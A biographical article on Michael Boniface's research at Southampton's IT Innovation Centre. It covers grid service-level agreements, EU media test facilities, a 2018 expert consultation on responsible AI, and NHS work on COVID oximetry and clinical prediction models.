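# Michael Boniface: career and research at the University of Southampton's IT Innovation Centre

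## Posts held and early research on shared computing, 2000–2010

Michael Boniface is a professor of information technology at the University of Southampton and director of its IT Innovation Centre, an applied research group inside the School of Electronics and Computer Science. He joined in 2000, and his early projects let companies run work on each other's computers. Later projects built European test facilities for internet services, and since about 2017 he has worked mostly on health data, clinical prediction and whether AI systems are trustworthy.

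A different Michael Boniface works in Scottish technology. He runs Kythera.AI, which supplies AI products to the games industry, according to a short profile titled *Michael Boniface*. ITEC's *Mr Michael Boniface* lists him as chair of the Scottish Government's AI working group. Remarks on Scottish AI policy attributed to a Michael Boniface are almost certainly his.

### The IT Innovation Centre and its funders

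The IT Innovation Centre builds research techniques into systems that outside partners can try. Much of this work happens in collaborative projects with other researchers, companies and technology users, according to the centre's *About Us*, and it usually produces demonstrators, proof-of-principle software and technical reports. The centre also sells contract research and consultancy.

Most of the large projects from Boniface's first two decades received money from the European Union's framework programmes, its multi-year research budgets (the Sixth and Seventh, then Horizon 2020, now Horizon Europe). British funding came early on from the Department of Trade and Industry, and later from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research, and the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which funds applied health research.

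This kind of funding shapes what researchers study, because a funder publishes a call on a theme, consortia bid, and the winners must deliver a fixed set of reports and software over a few years. In April 2017 the University of Southampton announced eight Horizon 2020 grants at once in *IT Innovation Centre secures over €4m of European funding* (2017). They covered topics including transport data, data protection in the cloud, media services and the exchange of health information across borders. Although the titles don't make the connection obvious, the projects share the technical problem of how several owners can use computers, data or services together while each keeps control of its own. Engineers call this arrangement a federated system, and Boniface's profiles list federated systems management among his research interests.

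### Posts and titles

Before joining the University of Southampton, Boniface spent several years at Nortel Networks, a telecommunications equipment maker, where he worked on making different networks operate together. This is according to his archived university staff profile, *Professor Michael Boniface CEng MIET*.

A CV on the 2018 website of SEMANTiCS, a conference series on semantic technologies, describes Boniface as Professor and Technical Director of the centre, responsible for technical strategy across its projects. The text is probably older than the site, since it credits him with over 16 years' experience, which would date it to 2016 if counted from 2000. The same CV appears on the 2020 SEMANTiCS site, on a page titled *Michael Boniface*, where the only talk listed is from 2016. The CV also lists a BEng in multimedia communications. No public source mentions a further degree.

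No public source dates his promotion to professor or his appointment as director. He was a professor by 2018 and probably by 2016. The archived staff profile lists him as Director and describes his work on FLAME, which ran from 2017 to 2020, in the present tense, so he had probably become director by the end of 2020. The firmest confirmation is the University of Southampton's *WSI Associate Director Professor Michael Boniface appointed to key research role* (July 2025), which names him as the centre's director and puts the value of the international projects he had led at over £14 million.

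He probably still holds the post in 2026, though this is slightly less certain. His current University of Southampton staff profile gives the title without a date, but the profile is not fully up to date, since it lists him as leading a theme from the phase of ARC Wessex, NIHR's regional research collaboration, that ended in spring 2026. For 2026 itself, NIHR ARC Wessex's *About us* names him co-director of the collaboration's new phase, although the University of Southampton's *Over £16 million for health and care research* (2025) calls him both co-director and Deputy Director. He has also held senior titles at UKRI's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub.

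Sources also disagree about Boniface's professorial title and his role at the Web Science Institute, Southampton's interdisciplinary institute for the web and AI. His current staff profile lists him as "Professorial Fellow of Information Technology", the archived one as "Professorial Fellow of Information Systems", and a third University of Southampton profile, *Professor Michael Boniface*, as "Professor of Information Technology". The university's news releases simply call him Professor. The archived profile also lists him as Director of the Web Science Institute. This appears to be a mistake, since the institute's *WSI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists Wendy Hall as Director and Boniface as an Associate Director, which is consistent with his current profile.

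### Museum images, health records and the grid

Boniface's earliest listed Southampton paper, written with Allen, Lewis and Martinez for the 2002 World Wide Web conference, was about searching across separate multimedia collections. Such a search can use metadata, such as a picture's catalogue entry, or content, such as its colours and shapes. In 2003 he published two papers with a larger team, one on running both kinds of search over several databases and one on museum information. In 2005 he and P. Wilken extended this work on linking separately owned systems to medicine with ARTEMIS, a project on secure exchange between healthcare information systems.

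Boniface's best-documented work of the decade was for SIMDAT, a European project on grid computing for industry. A grid links computers from different organisations so a user can run a large calculation on machines elsewhere. Grid computing was a forerunner of the commercial cloud. The Southampton group supplied GRIA, a layer of software between the user's application and the provider's machines.

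In academic grids of the time, laboratories pooled their resources in a "virtual organisation" with a common purpose and a single set of access rules. In *Grid-Based Business Partnerships Using Service Level Agreements* (2006), Boniface, Phillips and Surridge argued that this suits companies badly because it is expensive to set up and leaves suppliers no room to compete on price or quality. They instead proposed service level agreements (SLAs), contracts between one provider and one customer that state what a service must deliver, how the parties measure it and what happens if it fails.

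An earlier version, GRIA 4, had tried a similar approach, but it went wrong, according to the paper. Users had to declare the resources each job would need, and the system killed any job that used more, so users padded their estimates. Providers took the padded figures at face value and turned work away while machines that could have done it stood idle. The redesign limited a customer's total use over a period, across all jobs, and no longer required users to predict what each job would need.

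### How GRIA used service level agreements

The fullest account of the redesigned system is by Boniface, Phillips and colleagues, in *Dynamic Service Provisioning Using GRIA SLAs*, a paper for a workshop in Vienna in September 2007. Suppose an engineering firm wants to run simulations on a supplier's machines. The exchange goes like this:

1. The supplier installs the services it wants to sell, such as one that runs computing jobs, and publishes contract templates for them.
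2. The customer fills in a template and returns it as a proposal. A program called the SLA manager accepts or refuses it, after comparing the supplier's capacity with its existing commitments.
3. On acceptance the customer receives a reference to the agreement, and every later request must carry it. The service rejects a request that has no reference, falls outside the agreement or comes from a user without access rights.
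4. The service checks with the SLA manager whether the agreement covers the work, and sends it usage reports.
5. The SLA manager adds up the reports and charges the customer. If the customer exceeds a limit, or the machines are about to overload, it instructs the service to cut the load.

Automation mattered commercially because staff time can easily become the largest cost of running a service in a business grid, as Boniface and colleagues had pointed out in 2006. If a person had to negotiate the contract for a small job, the cost of their time would use up the profit.

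The SLA manager is designed to handle every "metric" in the same way, whether it is processors, disc space or video frames, as a rate at one moment and as a total over time. In the 2007 paper's example, a job starts on one processor and stops five minutes later. The manager receives two reports, a rate of one and then a rate of zero, and calculates a total of 1 × 5 × 60 = 300 CPU-seconds.

Converting totals back to rates is less exact. If a service reports only a total for an interval, the software assumes steady use throughout. For example, if a service reports 3,600 CPU-seconds between 10:30 and 11:30 and a limit applies from 10:00 to 11:00, half the reported interval falls within the limit's period. The software therefore counts 1,800 CPU-seconds towards the limit, even if the job did nearly all its work after 11:00. The 2006 paper acknowledges that this is an approximation and recommends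 that services report rates directly where they can.

Customers mostly don't want to buy CPU-seconds, so GRIA had "private constraints", limits that the SLA manager enforces but the customer never sees. In the paper's example, a film company's contract allows 1,000 rendered video frames a day, and the supplier privately sets limits of 50 CPU-hours a day and 100 gigabytes of disc. This gives the customer a simpler contract, but it depends on the supplier's estimate being right. Fifty CPU-hours shared among 1,000 frames is 180 CPU-seconds each. If each frame needed 240, the job would reach the hidden limit after 750 frames, while the customer still expected 250 more.

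Charges could include a signing fee, a subscription and a price per unit that changes with volume. The paper's sample tariff is $0.01 per CPU-second up to 3,600 and $0.05 beyond that. For example, a customer who used 5,000 CPU-seconds in a billing period would pay $36 for the first 3,600 and $70 for the remaining 1,400, or $106 before any fees.

### Acting before a contract fails

The new element in 2007 was dynamic provisioning, which means starting extra copies of a service when demand rises. The customer doesn't have to notice, because jobs go to a single entry point and the software spreads them over however many copies are running.

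To know when to add a copy, the supplier watches the queue. The experimental contracts promised an average queue length below 4, and a private constraint set an earlier alarm at 2. The SLA manager calculated the average by a simple rule:

average queue length per service = jobs queued under the agreement ÷ copies of the service running

Suppose six jobs are waiting and two copies are running. The average is 3, so the supplier is within the contract but past its own alarm, and the system starts another copy. With three copies the average is exactly 2, which still fails a test of "below 2". A fourth brings it to 1.5. (The job numbers are illustrative; the limits and the rule are the paper's.)

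Some measures don't combine this easily. If ten jobs on one copy waited two minutes on average and a single job on another waited thirteen, the mean of the two averages is 7.5 minutes, but the average over all eleven jobs is 3 minutes. Boniface and colleagues suggested that copies send their raw measurements to a central point, which does the calculation once.

They also had to choose whether customers should share copies of a service or have their own. Sharing lets a supplier move an urgent customer's jobs up the queue, but the software must then track which customer made each request within every copy. The team assigned each copy to a single agreement, which makes monitoring simpler. But when no spare machine is left, the supplier can suspend or remove one customer's copy to meet another's guarantee.

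The paper discusses a strategy for a supplier that cannot meet all its contracts, which is to compare the penalties it would owe and breach the contract with the lowest one. The policies for doing this did not yet exist and were left to a second phase of development, along with the handling of conflicting quality targets, although this is arguably the hardest part of the problem for a commercial provider. The paper also gives no measurements of how many breaches the early alarm prevented or how much better the machines were used. It is evidence for a workable design with a first implementation under test, but it does not show that the system achieved its stated aim of maximising the supplier's revenue.

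### Who used it

There is better evidence that companies tried the software. The 2006 paper describes an aerospace prototype with four separate GRIA providers: BAE Systems offered aerodynamics, EADS aero-acoustics, the software firm MSC structural analysis, and the University of Southampton design optimisation. The drug company GSK used GRIA with the biotechnology firm Inpharmatica and academic groups. Audi and Renault deployed it in car design. The SLA software was free and open source.

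According to Boniface's University of Southampton profile, his research from 2000 to 2010 influenced the service strategies of IBM, GSK, Audi, BAE Systems, EADS, Fujitsu, British Telecom, Microsoft and Pinewood Studios. The 2006 paper partly supports this by showing that four of the nine used GRIA in a publicly funded project. Neither GRIA paper names the other five as users, and use in a funded trial does not establish influence on a company's strategy. The claim may well be true of some of the companies, but it needs evidence from them.

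### Real-time services and security in the cloud, 2010

By 2010 the setting had changed from grids to clouds, where a provider rents out virtual machines on demand. Boniface and twelve co-authors presented *Platform-as-a-service architecture for real-time quality of service management in clouds* in Barcelona that year. "Platform as a service" means that the customer rents a ready environment for running applications rather than only the machines. Real-time use makes the old queueing problem harder, because a batch of engineering jobs can wait an hour, while a film editor or an online class notices a delay of seconds. Two of his other 2010 papers cover these uses, one on modelling film post-production and one on e-learning with timing guarantees on a platform called IRMOS.

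Boniface's other line of research was security between organisations. He and four others, including Mike Surridge, his co-author on both GRIA papers, submitted *On-Demand Dynamic Security for Risk-Based Secure Collaboration in Clouds* to a 2010 IEEE conference in Miami. Risk-based security sets protections according to how likely a threat is and how much damage it would do. This suits partners who share some systems for one project but compete elsewhere, because a single fixed rule would be too loose for some of their data and too strict for the rest.

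## European test facilities and a consultation on responsible AI, 2010–2019

During the 2010s, Boniface's projects moved towards testing internet services with the public. GRIA and the cloud projects that followed it had measured processors, queues and delays, but these measurements don't show whether people like a service or would pay for it. By 2018 his group was also asking outside experts what research responsible AI would need.

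### Why the EU paid for shared facilities

Testing a new service with real users is expensive for a single company. A firm that wants to test a skiing app, for example, needs a cooperative resort, a network that works on the mountain, volunteers, and legal advice about tracking them. The European Union's Future Internet Research and Experimentation (FIRE) programme funded test facilities that many teams could share.

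FIRE's existing facilities lacked suitable resources for media researchers and could not support real-world trials, according to the entry for Boniface's project EXPERIMEDIA in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. The entry is the project's own case for funding, so it may overstate these shortcomings.

In 2010 Boniface joined the steering committee of the European Future Internet Assembly, and he chaired the Future Internet Socio-Economics working group until 2014, according to his University of Southampton profile. His work there dealt with how companies that depend on each other's networks, machines and data can tell whether a new service will perform well, win acceptance and pay for itself.

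He was a lead researcher on a related project, SESERV (Socio-Economic Services for European Research Projects), according to its University of Southampton page. His archived university profile lists SESERV reports from 2011 on the economic and social sides of internet research, and a paper from the same year on "tussles", which are conflicts between parties who share a network but want different things from it.

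FED4FIRE and its successor FED4FIRE+ (2012–2021) linked existing test facilities into a federation, which Boniface's profile describes as the largest in Europe. According to the profile, he helped secure €21 million for the two projects, alongside the research institutes IMEC and Fraunhofer. This is presumably the total for all the partners, and the profile does not give Southampton's share.

### How an EXPERIMEDIA trial worked

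Boniface led EXPERIMEDIA from 2011 to 2015. The fullest account of its results is by Boniface, Modafferi and colleagues, in *Report on the Features and Opportunities for Networked Multimedia Systems*, dated November 2014. The project offered three venues:

- Schladming, an Austrian ski resort, for open trials with about 50 people.
- The Foundation of the Hellenic World, a Greek cultural centre with a domed virtual reality theatre, for about 30.
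- The Centre d'Alt Rendiment (CAR), a Spanish training centre for international athletes, for controlled trials with about five.

Research groups and companies applied through two open calls, and the project funded 16 experiments. Each team received access to a venue, its visitors or athletes, and a platform of media services with built-in performance reporting. The team built its trial around a "live event", which could range from a two-day ski championship with 1,000 spectators to an hour's training with a coach.

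The first call produced less than hoped. Boniface and colleagues reported that its teams were more interested in knowledge than in products, so the second call favoured small companies. They counted 18 technical outcomes across both calls. Five led towards commercial use, four deserved larger trials, eight still needed significant research and one could not deliver its benefit. These are the project's own judgements, and some of the commercial successes reported were still under negotiation.

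### Linking a slow server to an unhappy skier

Engineers distinguish quality of service, which is how well a system performs, from quality of experience, which is how its users perceive it. Laboratory studies had linked the two by holding other influences steady, but this is impossible in a setting such as a ski slope. The centre addressed this problem with a program called EXPERImonitor, which Phillips, Bashevoy and colleagues described in *Linking quality of service and experience in distributed multimedia systems using PROV* (2015).

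The main example is a trial of smart ski goggles at Schladming. A small screen in the goggles displayed information from an app on the skier's phone, and the skier controlled it with buttons on a wristband. The app drew on separate services for lift waiting times, weather and local tweets. At the end of the day the skiers filled in a questionnaire about the app, but they didn't know which services it used, so a skier who found it slow could not identify the cause.

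EXPERImonitor kept two linked records. One held measurements, including each service's response times and each skier's questionnaire answers. The other logged who used the app, which service the app then contacted, and when, using PROV, a standard format for recording where data came from and who handled it. Because each skier and service had the same identifier in both records, a researcher could trace a poor rating to the skier who gave it, see which services the app had contacted for them, and check how those services were performing at the time.

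In the paper's example, one of ten skiers, "Bob", rates the app poorly for responsiveness. The log shows that he tried the lift waiting service three times, waited a long time for each response and did not use the app after 09:59. The researcher plots everyone's requests against the service's response times and finds that the dissatisfied skiers used the service while it was failing.

Phillips and colleagues simulated these data, based on the real trial, to make the example clearer, so it illustrates the method and is not a finding about the goggles. Even with real data, the software could not have established why Bob stopped, since he might have lost interest anyway. Comparing skiers who used the service during the fault with those who used it at other times would be better evidence, but the sample was only ten people, and they were not randomly assigned to groups. Phillips and colleagues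 acknowledge this limit and leave the researcher to judge causes from knowledge of the trial.

Phillips and colleagues planned to extend the software for ProsocialLearn, a project on games that teach children social skills such as teamwork. They wanted to estimate children's emotions and engagement from their play and from video of their faces and movements. This is much more intrusive than a questionnaire, and the estimates are harder to check. Boniface provided the project's scientific leadership, according to his profile, and worked with teachers and game developers.

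### What the trials found about cost and privacy

EXPERIMEDIA's lift waiting service gave skiers information that Boniface and colleagues judged to be of high value, but producing it required expensive cameras at the lifts and expensive video analysis software. The service could continue only if the lift operators, the technology suppliers and the app's provider reached a commercial agreement. Another Schladming trial, PinPoint, displayed free public data about the area over the phone's camera view. This was worth little because the resort had few potential users and they could find the same information elsewhere.

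At CAR, the main demand was on the athletes' time. Athletes would not accept a sensor that restricted movement or took long to put on and calibrate, unless it offered something as valuable as avoiding injury.

Watching people this closely raised privacy problems, and the project worked under the EU data protection law then in force. It carried out a privacy impact assessment, which looks for risks early enough to change the design. Safeguards included encrypting data in transfer, controlling and recording access, and removing people's identities from the data on their own phones before it left the phone. The project also adopted the principle that the people observed should be the ones who benefit.

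An experiment called BLUE shows the limits of such safeguards. It used a Facebook game to work out museum visitors' cognitive profiles (roughly, how they process information) and compared the profiles with their movements and preferences. The team asked what would happen if an employer saw a profile or if a profile was wrong. They found that Facebook's rules did not require them to send it the profiles, but the project could not control what visitors shared with Facebook and their friends by posting their own profiles. Six of the 16 experiments relied on Facebook's programming interface, so the problem was not confined to BLUE.

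Boniface and colleagues concluded that privacy and ethical oversight are not barriers to this kind of research. The trials are good evidence that compliance was possible, but weaker evidence of how much it burdened the research, since nobody ran the same experiments without the safeguards.

### FLAME and the city as a test site

FLAME, which Boniface led from 2017, moved the trials from single venues to city networks. It started in Bristol and Barcelona, and its partners included Disney, the Flemish public broadcaster VRT and the network technology company InterDigital. It aimed to run media services on computers inside the city's own network, close to users, instead of in a distant data centre. This can reduce delays for uses such as augmented reality, where a late image no longer matches what the user is looking at.

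The project's report to the Commission, CORDIS's *Facility for Large-scale Adaptive Media Experimentation*, describes the design. A company wrote a template listing the parts of its service, with constraints on where and when they should run. A program called the orchestrator placed the parts on suitable machines. A monitoring system combined measurements from the network, the machines and the service. The platform could change which copies were running or where it sent users' requests. GRIA had already started extra copies of a service under load, but FLAME also had to determine where in a city to run them.

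Experiments were to assess performance, user acceptance and commercial viability, the same concerns as in Boniface's socio-economics work. According to the IT Innovation Centre, FLAME also reused techniques from ProsocialLearn for measuring how people interact with a system.

The trials' findings are much harder to establish. Slides from the IT Innovation Centre (2016) describe plans for more than 30 trials, including 20 by small companies and start-ups, and €2.2 million of spending on outside participants. According to Boniface's profile, 24 companies ran over 30 trials in Bristol, Barcelona, London and Sicily. The report to the Commission nominally covers the period up to September 2020, but it describes an early version of the platform and mentions only four experiments, in broadcasting and gaming. It contains no trial results. The profile's figures are plausible because they match the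 plan, but the report does not confirm them.

### What the two projects cost

Boniface's profiles give two different budgets for each project. The Commission's records settle most of the disagreement. (The totals below are sums of the amounts listed for each partner.)

| Project | Figures in his profiles | EU grant | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPERIMEDIA | €5 million and €10.8 million | €4.98 million | Not recorded |
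| FLAME | €6.2 million and €7 million | €5.00 million | €6.20 million |

FLAME's total cost was €6.2 million, according to CORDIS's *Igniting media revolution in the Future Internet*. The EU grant was €1.2 million less, a difference that exactly matches the combined costs of Disney's Swiss company and ETH Zurich, neither of which received EU money. The €7 million figure dates back at least to the launch announcement by the University of Southampton (2017), but the Commission's figures do not support it.

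The EU grant for EXPERIMEDIA was €5 million. The €10.8 million figure could be the project's total cost, but the partners would then have contributed about €5.8 million, more than the EU did. Without a record of that contribution, €5 million is the safer figure. Southampton's share of the grants was €0.79 million for EXPERIMEDIA and €2.61 million for FLAME.

### The 2018 consultation on responsible AI

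Through HUB4NGI, another EU project, which supported the Next Generation Internet initiative, the centre consulted experts on what research Europe should fund on the ethics, law and social effects of AI. *Responsible AI* (Taylor, Pickering and colleagues, 2018) reported the results that June. Boniface was the third of its three Southampton authors, and the other eight authors were outside experts in fields such as philosophy, robotics and security studies.

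The consultation used the Delphi method, in which experts are consulted in repeated rounds to find where they agree and differ. The team invited 88 people, chosen for their academic reputation, and expected 10–20% to reply.

1. Twelve experts answered two open questions, on what research was needed and why. Two researchers separately broke the answers down into statements, then agreed a common list.
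2. Ten experts marked whether they agreed or disagreed with each statement, and could add comments. Twenty-two statements reached consensus. The team used the comments to rewrite the rest as 18 new statements.
3. Eight experts voted on the new statements, and 11 reached consensus, making 33 in all.

Consensus meant that one side had more than twice as many votes as the other, with "agree" counted the same as "strongly agree". This is a fairly low bar, since a vote of 7 to 3 would pass, though the closest results were 6 to 2. A bigger weakness is that the document leaves out the seven statements that failed in the last round, although a Delphi study is meant to show disagreement as well as agreement. With so few people voting, the results are best read as the considered opinion of a small panel, not a measure of opinion in the field.

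The 33 statements fall under six themes: ethics, transparency, regulation and control, socioeconomic impact, design, and responsibility. The panel agreed unanimously on some that were hard to oppose, such as the call for research into AI's effects on workers. The only statement it rejected, by 6 to 1, was that research should concentrate on tasks where AI can outperform people. One member pointed out that a simple robot that helps an elderly person stay at home is useful even if a human carer would do better.

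The votes on control and responsibility were more specific:

| Statement, in shortened form | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AI needs certification, with defined criteria | 10 | 0 |
| People need ways to monitor and constrain AI, including stop controls | 9 | 1 |
| Research should establish who or what is liable in different cases | 7 | 1 |
| Data sources and algorithmic decisions both need transparency | 8 | 2 |
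| Research should examine whether AI decisions can be reversed | 8 | 2 |
| People, not AI systems, bear responsibility, and developers are responsible for their tools | 8 | 2 |

Taylor and colleagues recommended that certification assess how a technology is used as well as the technology itself, because the same algorithm can be harmless in a game and dangerous in a car. A new application of an existing system might therefore need a new assessment. One panel member expected general safety criteria to be extremely hard to write, and preferred a regulator that gradually widens the settings in which a system may operate. The three European policy documents that the team used for comparison called for safety testing or requirements, but none called for certification.

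The document also recommends an audit trail that records each AI decision together with its input data and any training data. The panel had voted only for transparency about data and decisions, and gave no reasons, so the more detailed proposal seems to be the writers' own. The audit trail resembles the log that EXPERImonitor kept of its users and services.

The recommendations for stopping a system range from human monitoring to a kill switch, and these controls must themselves fail safely. The one dissenter thought that a human override would occasionally make things worse. Reversing a decision also does not necessarily undo all its effects. For example, a company could withdraw a discriminatory decision and still have a damaged reputation.

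The 8 to 2 vote on liability is an imprecise measure of the panel's view because the statement combined two claims. Most of the disagreement was about whether developers are responsible, since they can't control every use of their tools. Taylor and colleagues therefore separated the claims. They recommended that humans remain ultimately liable for the foreseeable future, and that researchers work out which human is liable in each setting.

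The panel's votes and comments are anonymous, and the document does not attribute any opinion to Boniface individually, so the results do not establish his personal views. The document describes the AI of 2018, which Taylor and colleagues considered "closer to intelligent tools than sentient artificial beings". The panel backed research into threats from future AI by 8 to 2, but one supporter thought the matter was then too distant for major funding.

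Taylor and colleagues attached an exception to the recommendation on human responsibility. If artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) or superintelligence became a realistic prospect, they wrote, human responsibility alone might not be adequate, and researchers would need to study where responsibility lies when an AI system takes part in a decision. The panel never voted on this exception. The nearest statement, which called for research into "AI responsibility" in networks of people and machines, passed by 8 to 2. Its only comment came from a supporter, who wanted the research to divide responsibility among the human designers and give none to the AI.

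## Health data and clinical prediction in the NHS, from 2017

Boniface's move into health research began with two Horizon 2020 projects, according to his archived University of Southampton profile. In CrowdHEALTH his teams worked on sorting populations by risk to inform health policy, and in BigMedilytics on predictions to help people manage chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a group of incurable lung diseases. He had worked on linking healthcare systems as early as 2005, but the newer projects used patients' data to predict their outcomes.

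### The Hampshire coalition and the Social Data Foundation

In 2019 Boniface provided strategic leadership for the Coalition for Innovation and Digital Health Research, according to his University of Southampton profile. Its partners were the NHS in Hampshire and the Isle of Wight, three hospital trusts and the Wessex Academic Health Science Network, which helps the NHS take up new technology. They wanted to link research data with routine care records and use both for medical discovery.

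The coalition's work led to a proposal for the Social Data Foundation, a body that would govern the sharing of health and social care data on behalf of those who supply the data, those who use it and those it describes. A 2020 white paper and a 2022 article in the journal *Data and Policy* describe the proposal. The earlier federated systems posed a similar problem, but here patients also have a stake in how others use the data.

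According to the profile, the Foundation contributed to national policy on secure data environments, where approved researchers can analyse records without taking copies away. The profile mentions no data shared through the Foundation, so it does not establish that the Foundation ever operated.

The team obtained data for its prediction studies by more conventional routes. The NHS Health Research Authority and a university ethics committee approved two studies of Southampton's emergency department. The researchers then received records in which codes replaced patients' identities, and they did not have the key to the codes.

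### Oxygen readings as a warning of severe COVID-19

Some people with COVID-19 have dangerously low blood oxygen before they feel breathless, so they may seek help too late. A pulse oximeter, a cheap device that clips onto a finger, can detect the low oxygen. In early 2020 it was unclear how well a reading taken outside hospital predicted what would happen to the patient.

*Validation of oxygen saturations measured in the community by emergency medical services* (Inada-Kim, Chmiel and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,080 adults with confirmed COVID-19 who were taken by ambulance to two north Hampshire hospitals between March and July 2020. It compares each patient's first oxygen reading with what happened to them over the next 30 days. Boniface was the third of seven authors.

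The main measure was the AUROC, which is the chance that a test ranks a random patient who had the outcome as riskier than a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. For admission to intensive care, oxygen alone scored 0.753, and NEWS2, the standard NHS score that combines seven observations, scored 0.731. The study suggests that this one reading does about as well as NEWS2, but it does not show that oxygen is better, because the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

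To use the reading for decisions, a service has to choose a threshold:

| Threshold for concern | Intensive care patients identified | Other patients correctly ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or below | 51% | 87% |
| 92% or below | 66% | 82% |
| 94% or below | 74% | 71% |
| 96% or below | 85% | 51% |

At a threshold of 94%, the test would have flagged 353 patients. Only 58 patients in the study went into intensive care, so at least 295 of those warnings would have been false alarms by this measure. (The paper's abstract lists the 94% results under a threshold of 93%, which appears to be a mistake.)

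Admission to intensive care is also an imperfect measure of severe illness. Patients aged 80 or over made up 50 of the 78 deaths but only 5 of the 58 intensive care admissions, presumably because doctors often judged that it would not help them. A preliminary version in November 2020 used death as the main outcome. The change probably matters little, since oxygen predicted death about equally well (0.778).

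Inada-Kim and colleagues thought the biggest source of bias was that the study did not include patients whom ambulance crews had assessed and left at home. Home monitoring matters most for these patients. Ambulance crews took the readings, so the study did not test whether patients could monitor themselves reliably.

### How far the national programme came from Hampshire

NHS England launched COVID Oximetry @home in November 2020. People at higher risk received an oximeter, took readings three times a day for up to 14 days and reported them by app or phone. According to Boniface's profile, he initiated a regional project called RECOxCARE, which Matt Inada-Kim then scaled up into the £60 million national programme, and the World Health Organization adopted the clinical model.

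The link with Hampshire is credible. North Hampshire ran a first-wave pilot that treated about 1,600 people with suspected COVID-19, and Inada-Kim, a doctor there, was also NHS England's national clinical lead for deteriorating patients. But the programme had other sources. A separate team at Imperial College London analysed data from 908 of the 1,338 people enrolled at four pilot sites, and reported that its findings contributed to the national rollout (Clarke, Flott and colleagues, *Assessing the safety of home oximetry for COVID-19*, 2021). Local services were already running in several parts of England, and the NHS had been supplying them with oximeters since May 2020, according to NHS England's *COVID Oximetry @home evaluation* (2021).

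The pilot and early analyses may well have influenced NHS England's national recommendation. The oxygen study cannot have prompted it, because the paper's introduction describes the recommendation as already announced.

The evaluation neither confirms nor rules out the £60 million figure. At 22 sites, running the service cost an average of £527 per patient monitored. Multiplying this by the 26,361 patients on record gives about £14 million, but many areas submitted incomplete records, and the £60 million could include equipment, set-up costs or a longer period. The claim about the World Health Organization also needs confirmation from the organisation.

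### Whether home monitoring saved lives

As guarantor, Boniface took overall responsibility for the Hampshire team's own evaluation. It covered November 2020 to March 2021 and compared 115 patients who entered hospital after home monitoring with 633 who came directly through the emergency department. About 5% of the monitored patients died within 30 days and their average stay was 7.1 days, compared with 21% and 13.2 days for the others. After adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, the monitored patients' odds of death were 79% lower.

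This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Monitoring can send people to hospital while they are only mildly ill, including some who would have recovered at home. Including these patients lowers the monitored group's death rate even if monitoring saves no lives. The team acknowledged this problem and had no measure of how ill patients were on arrival.

The national evaluations avoided this problem by looking at everyone eligible in an area, whether or not they had enrolled. *Population-level impact of a pulse oximetry remote monitoring programme on mortality* (Beaney, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) used areas' different start dates to compare outcomes before and after each launch. The odds of death were 6% higher after launch, but the uncertainty range ran from 7% lower to 21% higher, so there was no clear effect. Emergency attendances and hospital admissions both rose by 12%.

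Another national study, *The impact of remote home monitoring of people with COVID-19* (2022), compared areas by the share of older people enrolled. Each 10% increase in coverage was associated with 2% fewer deaths, but the confidence interval ran from a 4% fall to a 1% rise. A third team compared areas with high and low enrolment and also found no difference in deaths.

These results are weak evidence that the programme failed, because so few people took part. Records showed that only 2.1% of eligible people with a positive test had enrolled, although this is probably an underestimate. If enrolment was 2.5%, and monitoring halved the risk of death for enrolled people who started at average risk, total deaths would have fallen by only about 1.25%, far too little for the before-and-after study to detect.

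The most encouraging national result comes from *Evaluating the impact of a pulse oximetry remote monitoring programme on mortality* (Beaney, Clarke and colleagues, 2023), which matched 639 enrolled emergency patients with similar patients who had not enrolled. The enrolled patients had 52% lower odds of death, though they returned to hospital more often. This is consistent with monitoring bringing people back in time, but staff chose whom to enrol and may have chosen people likely to do well. A benefit for some patients is plausible, but the evidence does not support the size of the effect in the Hampshire evaluation.

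### Predicting who will return to the emergency department

The team also used hospital records to look for patients whom doctors might be sending home too soon. *Using explainable machine learning to identify patients at risk of reattendance* (Chmiel, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained to predict which patients would return within 72 hours. The data covered 44,294 visits to Southampton's emergency department that ended in discharge, from April 2019 to January 2020. The team trained the model on 80% of the patients and tested it on the rest. Boniface was the fifth of nine authors.

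The model combined many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs included the patient's complaint, medical history, vital signs and recent visits. Its AUROC was 0.747, which the team called moderate.

They explained its predictions with SHAP, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs. For example, suppose the average risk of return is 5% and the model predicts 12% for one patient. SHAP might add 5 percentage points for recent visits and 3 for a medical condition, and subtract 1 for the time of day. A doctor could then see whether the prediction depends on something relevant.

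Medical history and recent visits most influenced the model's predictions of who would return. One group of 341 visits, mostly by frequent attenders, had a return rate of 31%, compared with 4.9% overall. Chmiel and colleagues suggested community support for such patients. They also warned that SHAP shows what the model relies on, not what causes people to return.

Only about one patient in twenty returns, so if a model raises many alerts, most of them will be wrong. The team therefore proposed a setting that would flag only 1.7% of discharges, or about two a day. Around 44% of these alerts would be correct, but the system would miss 85% of the patients who return.

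The model could also disadvantage people with no history at the hospital. Someone with several long-term illnesses who had always been treated elsewhere would appear healthy in its data. Chmiel and colleagues recommended adding family doctors' records, testing the model at other hospitals and running a randomised trial before use. They also expected doctors' written notes to improve predictions. Juang, Cai and colleagues have since built a model that includes such notes, using 184,653 records from a hospital in Taiwan (*Deep Learning for Emergency Department Sustainability*, 2026).

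### Detecting when a model's data have changed

Data drift occurs when a hospital's patients change from those a model was trained on, which can make its predictions unreliable. Concept drift occurs when similar patients start to have different outcomes, for example because a full hospital admits fewer of them. The Southampton team studied COVID-19 as an extreme case of drift.

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, used a model that predicts, soon after arrival, whether an emergency patient will need admission. Boniface was the last of the eight authors, a position that often goes to the senior researcher. The method works as follows:

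1. The team divided 82,402 visits by date. The model learned from the earliest 40,309. The next 37,367 served as the pre-pandemic test, and the last 4,726, from the lockdown of March 2020 onwards, as the pandemic test.
2. For every test visit, they used SHAP to calculate how much each input had contributed to the prediction.
3. They ignored the signs and turned the contributions into shares. In the earlier example, contributions of 5, 3 and −1 become 56%, 33% and 11%. Without this step, every input would have appeared more important during the pandemic, simply because a larger fraction of patients needed admission.
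4. They averaged each input's share by week and looked for changes.

The model's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. It showed no clear fall in the first weeks, although the patients had already changed. Average precision, another common measure, improved, but only because admissions had become more frequent. Someone monitoring the model by these scores could easily have missed the change in patients.

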